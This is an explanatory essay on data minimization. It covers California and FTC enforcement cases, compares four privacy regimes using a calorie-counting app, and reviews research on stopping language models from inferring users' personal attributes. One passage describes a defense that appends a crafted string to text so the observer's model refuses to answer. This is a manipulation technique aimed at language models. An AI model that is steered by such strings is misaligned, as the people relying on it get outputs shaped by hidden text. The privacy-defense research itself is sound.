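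Pillsbury's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026) describes California's first public enforcement action focused on data minimization, a proposed $12.75 million settlement with General Motors (GM) on May 8, 2026. GM had collected driving and location data to operate OnStar, its connected car service. According to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*, GM kept the data long after using it for OnStar and sold it to brokers, who intended to resell it for use in setting insurance rates. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from these sales nationwide. The California Attorney General said when announcing the settlement that companies "can't just hold on to data and use it later for another ...".

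Other California cases involved much less data. In August 2026, the state's privacy agency ordered the data broker LocateSmarter to pay $116,490 for registering late and requiring people to give part of their Social Security number before they could opt out (CalPrivacy, 2026). Finnegan (2026), a law firm, sees the Social Security number requirement as a minimization issue because the broker collected more information than it needed to process the requests.

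An earlier settlement with the health website Healthline is closer to the problem of sensitive inferences. RiskTemplate's *Data Privacy* (2026), an unsigned guide, reports that Healthline sent advertising companies the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested that the reader had a particular illness. California treated this as a violation of purpose limitation. Many readers were presumably healthy, but the state did not have to establish which ones were ill.

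Some settlements require deletion as well as a fine, because a fine alone leaves the company with data it should not have kept. GM agreed to delete the driving data it had collected before the settlement, according to McDonald Hopkins' *California announces $12.75 million data minimization settlement with GM*. The FTC has gone further by requiring companies to delete models, including Everalbum, which had trained face recognition on its users' photos, and, in 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. WW's weight-loss app Kurbo had allegedly collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

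Deleting the model matters because a company that had to delete only the photos would keep most of what it gained from them. But the FTC based these cases on deception or children's privacy law, since the United States has no general federal minimization rule. A deletion order also can't recover data that the company has already sold.

### Three features of a calorie counter

The regimes differ most clearly when applied to the same product. Suppose a calorie-counting app analyzes a photo of a meal, keeps the photo to train its model, and asks for access to the user's whole photo library. The vendor mentions all three in its privacy notice but doesn't ask for separate consent, and the meal photo shows only food. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on this combination, so the answers in the table are interpretations of the rules.

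| Rule | Analyze the photo | Keep it for training | Require the whole library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Allowed | Possible as a legitimate interest, but not as part of the contract | Not allowed for a simple calorie estimate |
| Colorado's approach | Allowed | Probably allowed, because the notice mentions it | Depends on the purpose in the notice |
| California | Allowed | Allowed only if compatible with the context and proportionate | Probably not allowed |
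| Maryland | Allowed | Arguable | Not allowed unless a feature the user requested needs it |

The analysis is easy to justify because the app can't estimate the calories without seeing the meal, but it doesn't need the photo's coordinates. Under Article 25, the vendor should have the app remove them before sending the picture. In Maryland, exact coordinates would have to pass the strict test, which they would fail unless the user had asked for something like a map of restaurant meals.

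Training on users' photos is the most disputed use. Under the GDPR, the vendor can't justify it as necessary to perform its contract with the user, because the user gets the same estimate if the vendor deletes the photo a minute later. The vendor could claim a legitimate interest in improving its product. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the Court did not rule this out, but it doubted that Meta's interest in product improvement could override its users' rights, given the scale of the processing. A calorie counter that trained only on cropped pictures of food would have a better case.

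In California, the vendor would have to show that users could reasonably expect the training. Pillsbury advises companies that use old customer data to train AI to ask whether the training is necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected the data. A vendor that had kept photos for years and then decided to train a model would be in a position much like GM's. In Maryland, the vendor could argue that training is compatible with its disclosed purposes, or that retraining the model helps to "maintain" the product.

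The answers change if the training data is sensitive. Suppose the vendor wants to label the photos of users with diabetes to improve its advice to them. In the EU, it could ask for their explicit consent, but in Maryland consent would not be enough, because the calorie estimate doesn't strictly require the label. The vendor would have to offer a separate product, such as a diabetes program, for which the label was strictly necessary.

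Access to the whole library would not count as necessary under the reasoning in the train ticket case, because a user can choose one picture. The vendor might reply that some people want the app to find meals they forgot to record. It could then limit its request to those people, as SNCF Connect could limit its own to passengers on night trains. Under Colorado's approach, the vendor could include "finding forgotten meals" among its purposes and argue that this requires the library. The difference matters to users because an app with broad access can find screenshots and insurance cards, as the Priva-See experiment showed.

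### The business case against strict rules

Businesses have several objections to rules like Maryland's. Retailers argued that a shop opening a new branch has always been able to get a list of local households and send them ads, and should be able to do the same online. People who have never heard of a shop can't have requested anything from it. Retailers also argued that personalized marketing does no harm. Advertising pays for many free apps, and some users would rather see targeted ads than pay for a subscription.

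For AI products, the best argument is that training on real inputs improves them. A calorie counter trained on studio photos of American food may do badly on a Nigerian stew in a dim kitchen, and the obvious remedy is to train it on its users' pictures. Developers also can't always predict which data will be useful. Pl@ntNet's use of queries to map wild plants shows that a second use of data can be valuable and that many users may welcome it.

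A strict necessity rule can also override a user's own choice. Someone willing to donate years of meal and blood sugar records might be unable to do so under Maryland's test, however well they understood the request. Byte Back adds that the act doesn't specify whose perspective determines necessity, so presumably the company can decide for itself, whereas the consumer decides under a consent rule. According to the blog, Maryland's rules might therefore sometimes protect people less than existing law does.

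These objections justify optional data donation better than they justify collecting everything by default. A vendor can ask users to contribute photos for training, much as researchers recruited volunteers for the wearable studies. But volunteers may differ from other users, which could make the model worse for people who don't volunteer. The argument about advertising is weaker for sensitive data, since a free app can show ads based on the page a user is viewing without knowing whether that person has diabetes. Still, vague terms such as "strictly necessary" burden small companies, which can't easily afford lawyers to interpret them.

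### What necessary data can still reveal

Even perfect compliance with minimization would leave many sensitive inferences possible. The argument has three premises.

1. Minimization allows a company to collect the data that its product needs.
2. Some products with a single function need data that is rich in personal detail.
3. Such data can support sensitive inferences, even after the company has removed everything unnecessary.

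The law establishes the first premise. The second is true of transcribers and sleep trackers but mostly false of plant identifiers. Whether the third is true depends on the inference. Wrist movement can reveal a lot about some diseases, but the model that detected depression well in Aachen did much worse in Oldenburg. The conclusion is therefore sound for some narrow tools and nearly irrelevant to others.

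Purpose limitation arguably forbids the inference even when minimization allows the data. A company that receives a recording to transcribe cannot use it to screen the speaker for depression, because that is a different and hardly compatible purpose. Maryland's act is particularly clear here. If a calorie counter used meal photos to label someone "probably diabetic", the label would be health data, and the vendor could not justify it as strictly necessary for counting calories.

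The reply is correct about what the law permits, but in practice it depends on the vendor obeying a rule that outsiders can rarely check. In the California cases, the violation involved something other people could observe. GM sold data to other companies, Healthline sent article titles to advertisers, and LocateSmarter made its excessive demand of everyone who tried to opt out. A vendor leaves much less evidence if it runs one more model on its own server and uses the result only to decide which offers a customer sees.

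Regulators can inspect a company's data processing to some extent. The GDPR requires the company to demonstrate that its processing is necessary. Maryland requires companies to assess high-risk processing, including "each algorithm that is used", and the state can demand to see the assessment. But the company writes the assessment itself, and a vendor that hides an inference from its users might also omit it from the assessment.

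Minimization is easier to enforce than a limit on how data may be used, because a researcher can often observe what an app sends, even if nobody outside the company can see what happens to the data afterwards. It also protects people from thieves, who would ignore a limit on use. For a transcription tool, the most useful part of minimization may be the limit on storage. The vendor needs the recording only until the transcript is ready. If it then deletes the recording, nobody can later analyze the speakers' pauses for signs of depression, as Ellipsis Health did with an insurer's stored calls. However, the transcript would remain, and its words can also reveal illness.

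## Removing revealing detail before data is sent

If a recording stays on the phone, or its revealing parts are removed before it is sent, its owner doesn't have to trust a vendor to delete the sensitive data. Researchers have tested several ways to remove such detail, from masking names to adding random noise. Users can often remove a lot without spoiling the tool's result, but protection that works against one model may fail against a stronger one. Some tools also can't work without the most revealing part of the data.

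### The least revealing input that still works

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, treat minimization as a search for the most private version of an input that still gets an acceptable result. In a simplified form, the problem is to choose the version x′ that

minimizes G(x′) subject to Q(x′) ≥ q

Here Q(x′) is the quality of the result and q is the lowest quality the user would accept. G(x′) is what an observer gains from seeing x′, which can be measured as

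G(x′) = A(x′) − A₀

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends measuring how much the data sent, x′, improves an observer's guesses about a private fact, because population frequencies alone make some facts easy to guess. This gain is A(x′) − A₀, where A(x′) is how often the observer guesses correctly after seeing x′ and A₀ is how often the observer would be right without it. If 60 percent of a plant identifier's users are women, someone who always guesses "woman" is right 60 percent of the time. A model that is right 70 percent of the time after seeing their photos has gained only 10 percentage points.

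Cropping the photo of the houseplant on the windowsill tightly to the leaf removes the medicine box, the church tower and the reflection. Stripping the metadata removes the coordinates and the time but leaves everything in the picture, so the user needs to do both. The app must also crop the photo before uploading it, since a crop made on the server happens after the full photo has been sent.

The best way to crop a photo depends on the question. If the user wants to know why a plant's leaves are yellow, a wider picture showing the pot and its distance from the window might improve the answer. The user could instead type "about a metre from a south-facing window", which reveals much less than a picture of the view outside.

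An app could also compute features on the phone and send only those. But features can reveal things unrelated to the tool's task, as the experiments on overlearning showed, so the app should still crop the picture first.

### How much a prompt can lose

Zhou and colleagues measured how much private detail people could leave out of real chatbot prompts. Their program could delete each name, place or similar detail, replace it with something vaguer (such as "a city in the U.S." for New York) or keep it. It tried the most private combinations first, put the missing details back into each answer, and stopped when another model judged the result as good as the original answer.

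With GPT-5 answering, the program could delete 85.7 percent of the details and make another 8.6 percent vaguer, and had to keep only 5.7 percent. With the smallest model tested, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, it had to keep 69.7 percent. More capable models seem to handle missing information better.

Deleting a detail protected it better than making it vaguer. Given the remaining text, two other models recovered 3 to 8 percent of the deleted details and 6 to 15 percent of those made vaguer, depending on the dataset.

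The search can't protect a real request because it compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt, which someone would already have sent. When the researchers asked models to decide in one step what to remove, most kept more than necessary. The study shows that people could send far less, but not how an app can reliably determine what to leave out.

A translator or grammar checker could also remove revealing details before sending text. For example, it could replace "Dr. Patel" in a letter with a placeholder, send the letter and restore the name afterwards. But some details affect the result. A translator may need to know whether "my friend" is a man or a woman to choose the right French word.

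### Rewriting text against a simulated observer

Masking names and places doesn't remove clues in the context. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of a comment by someone who saw the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark appeared in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, in Glendale, Arizona. A deleted fact may also be easy to guess. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) reports that a model picked the missing fact from four options 64 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, although a real observer rarely has such a short list.

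Staab and colleagues therefore used one language model to test another's rewriting.

1. One model guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. Another model removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
3. The guessing model tries again on the new text. The process ends when it can no longer guess, or after a set number of rounds.

In a test on 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7 percent of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3 percent after Microsoft's Azure software had masked the comments. After five rounds of rewriting, it guessed 41.6 percent. Precise facts were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got the country right in 46.1 percent of cases but the city in only 1.3 percent.

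Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a person writing about lipstick is a woman, so part of the 41.6 percent does not reflect information the text gave about that particular writer.

Rewritten texts were also easier to read and closer to the original meaning than masked texts. In a study with 50 people, they scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for masked texts. A loss of meaning that hardly matters in a Reddit comment could be serious in a letter to a doctor.

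The method works much less well without an exact list of the details to hide, and a user who doesn't know what a letter reveals can't supply one. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on invented medical appointments, meetings and chatbot sessions. It counted a person as identifiable if a model could recover a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the search to fewer than five Americans. When the texts stated the details plainly, the method left 2 percent of people identifiable with the exact list and 56 percent with a standard list from a common masking tool.

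### Making the observer's model refuse

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, extended this work with two defenses. One adds to Staab's method by showing the rewriting model which words seemed most important to the inference. On real Reddit comments, GPT-4o guessed 78.6 percent of attributes correctly from the originals, 41.4 percent after rewriting by Staab's method and 30.0 percent after the improved version. In a separate test of usefulness, the improved version scored 86.7 out of 100, slightly below the 88.3 for Staab's.

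The other defense leaves the user's words alone and adds a string of text that makes the observer's model refuse to guess. It cut the accuracy of one Llama 2 model from 53.7 to 1.7 percent, and of a Llama 3.1 model from 57.1 percent to zero. These are the study's most striking results, but they are weak evidence that the text is private, because it still contains all the clues. When the observer first had GPT-4o remove anything odd from the text, accuracy rose to 23.6 and 33.9 percent, respectively.

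Finding a suitable string also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues did not test this defense on GPT-4o or Gemini. It would be awkward to use with a translation tool, which might translate the string.

### Whether a stronger model undoes the protection

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) describe how an anonymizer can learn to fool only the model it trains against. When they penalized their anonymizer only if that model guessed correctly, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger model still recovered the facts. It learned to delete the clues when they penalized it for any confident guess, right or wrong.

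In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) compared weaker and stronger observers. They generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then asked models to name each person. The table shows how often three models with web search identified the person in 143 of these interviews.

| Model | Original | Names and places masked | Revealing passages deleted | False details inserted |
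|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 79.0% | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% | 54.5% | 56.6% |

Kimi K3 named more than three times as many people as GPT-4.1 Mini from the same masked texts, so a test with GPT-4.1 Mini alone would have made masking look more effective than it was. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without a provider's safeguards. Deleting revealing passages worked much better than masking, even though it changed only 2.6 percent of the characters. A small model chose the passages after learning from earlier identification attempts. False details also helped, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and disregarded them.

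Wen and Li picked the 143 interviews from those in which at least one model had already identified the person. The table therefore compares defenses and doesn't show how many ordinary interviews are at risk.

Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested anonymization methods on real interviews in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. An agent had found convincing matches for 53 of the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published, about 4 percent. After ordinary masking, models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53 people. Staab's method reduced this to between 10 and 12. A new method, which looks for unusual details in each interview and replaces them with vaguer wording, reduced it to between 0 and 7 and kept 72 to 76 percent of the information that the researchers had defined as useful.

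That is the most encouraging result for rewriting, but the test did not include the strongest models. A vendor may keep a text for years, so the protection must also work against future models.

Stored histories can also undermine careful editing. A user who removes a fact from today's letter may have sent the same fact last month, and Khan and colleagues found that weaker hints in other posts can often replace the deleted ones.

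### How well people do it themselves

Most people would have to remove revealing details without such software. For *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues surveyed 240 people in the United States in the summer of 2025. Each participant read four short invented comments. A language model could infer one of eight attributes from each comment, and participants rated how likely it was that each attribute could be inferred. The researchers then told them the correct attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it.

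Participants recognized the inferable attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent expected from random answers. They did best on location (67.5 percent) and worst on occupation (21.7 percent). After learning what a model could infer, 44 percent were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28 percent were not concerned about any.

Only 28 percent of participants' rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50 percent of ChatGPT's, which it produced with the same information and a simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, prevented the inference in at most 24 percent of the comments in which it found something to change, although its makers did not design it for that purpose.

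In one comment, an invented taxi driver felt more respected by passengers after turning 30. A participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which still suggested the occupation, while ChatGPT removed that clue by writing "interacting with them". But ChatGPT failed with a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. It replaced only the palace's name, while a participant also removed the monarch and the ornate halls.

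Among 124 rewrites examined in detail, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. It succeeded in 37 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for deleting words and 67 percent for making them more general. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these figures are useful for ranking the strategies but overstate how often each works.

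Participants also knew which attribute to hide, an advantage that users of a real tool lack. But they were editing a stranger's words, and people may take more care with their own.

### Differential privacy

All these methods depend on guessing what an observer can do. Differential privacy doesn't, because its limit on the effect of one person's data holds whatever the observer knows. A procedure M satisfies it if

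P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs. The smaller ε is, the less the output can reveal about that person.

Suppose the maker of a calorie-counting app wants to know how many of its 10,000 users have diabetes. Each phone secretly flips a coin. If it comes up heads, the phone sends the true answer. If it comes up tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user with diabetes therefore sends "yes" 75 percent of the time, and any other user 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

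If 10 percent of users have diabetes, about 30 percent of the answers will be "yes". The vendor can correct for the coin flips by calculating (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10, and with 10,000 users the estimate will usually be within 2 percentage points of the truth. But a "yes" from one user raises the probability that they have diabetes only from 10 to 25 percent.

This works because the noise averages out across many users, which doesn't happen in a single request. Suppose the calorie counter has to identify which of 1,000 dishes is in a photo. With the same ε, it could name the right dish at most 3/(3 + 999), or 0.3 percent, of the time on average. To be right 90 percent of the time, it would need an ε of about 9. A given output could then be 9,000 times as likely for one dish as for another, which is very little protection.

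Researchers have had the same difficulty with text. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) compares rewriting methods with ε between 250 and 2,500. Even at 250, e^ε has more than 100 digits, so the formula guarantees practically no privacy. Some methods still made the text much less useful, and those that kept it useful protected attributes less well. *DP-IPI* (2026) reports better results from rewriting only the indirect identifiers in hospital notes, which kept the notes about as useful as before. But the program has to find those identifiers first, and the noise doesn't protect any it misses.

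Differential privacy is better suited to protecting a vendor's statistics than its users' requests. If the vendor adds the noise on its own server, it sees the true data first.

### Processing on the phone or in a protected server

A phone that can do the whole task avoids this tradeoff. The vendor never receives the photo or recording, so nobody can steal or buy it from the vendor. But the app may still send the results, crash reports and usage records, and any connection reveals an IP address. A calorie counter that analyzes photos on the phone but backs up the diary online still gives its vendor a list of meals.

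The phone could also remove revealing details before the app contacts a server. Otherwise, users might have to send a private letter to one company to hide its contents from another. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh built an anonymizer that can run entirely on the user's device, at about 1 percent of the cost of the GPT-4o system it learned from. They report that it removed more private information than versions of Staab's method that used larger commercial models. But it has eight billion parameters, which is a lot for an ordinary phone.

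Confidential computing is designed to offer similar privacy on a remote server. The server's processor runs the program in an isolated, encrypted area of memory that the server's owner normally can't read. Before the phone sends anything, it checks an attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware that identifies the program. It then encrypts the photo so that only this program can open it.

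Confidential computing protects mainly against the server's owner and thieves, and much less against a vendor that wrote an intrusive program. The program sees the whole photo, so it could look for medicine boxes as well as leaves. An attestation proves which program is running, but users also need someone to inspect that program and confirm that it does only what the vendor promises. They have to trust the processor's maker too, and researchers have broken the isolation of several processors used for confidential computing. The service may still learn who sent a request and when, and anyone watching the connection can estimate the request's size.

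### When a tool needs the voice or the face

A transcriber needs speech to work, so minimization can't make its input harmless. Voice conversion partly addresses this by replacing the speaker's voice with an artificial one while keeping the words. This makes it harder to match the recording to others of the same person, and it should also remove or distort small vocal irregularities such as jitter.

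But the health studies suggest that a lot of revealing detail would remain. In the two German clinics, the lengths of pauses and utterances were the more reliable signs of depression, and a conversion that kept the speaker's timing would preserve them. Software could even out the pauses too, but the transcriber might then detect the ends of sentences less accurately. Even a perfect disguise of the voice would leave the words, which were all that Wen and Li's models used.

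Running speech recognition on the phone protects privacy better than altering the speaker's voice, because the recording never has to leave the phone. The user can then edit the transcript before sending it to a server for a summary.

How much of a photo an editing app needs to upload depends on the edit. To correct the colors of a holiday picture, the app could cover the faces before uploading it and put them back afterwards. To whiten someone's teeth, it needs to upload only the mouth. But smoothing wrinkles requires the face itself, because if the app substituted an artificial face, the edited picture would show a different person.
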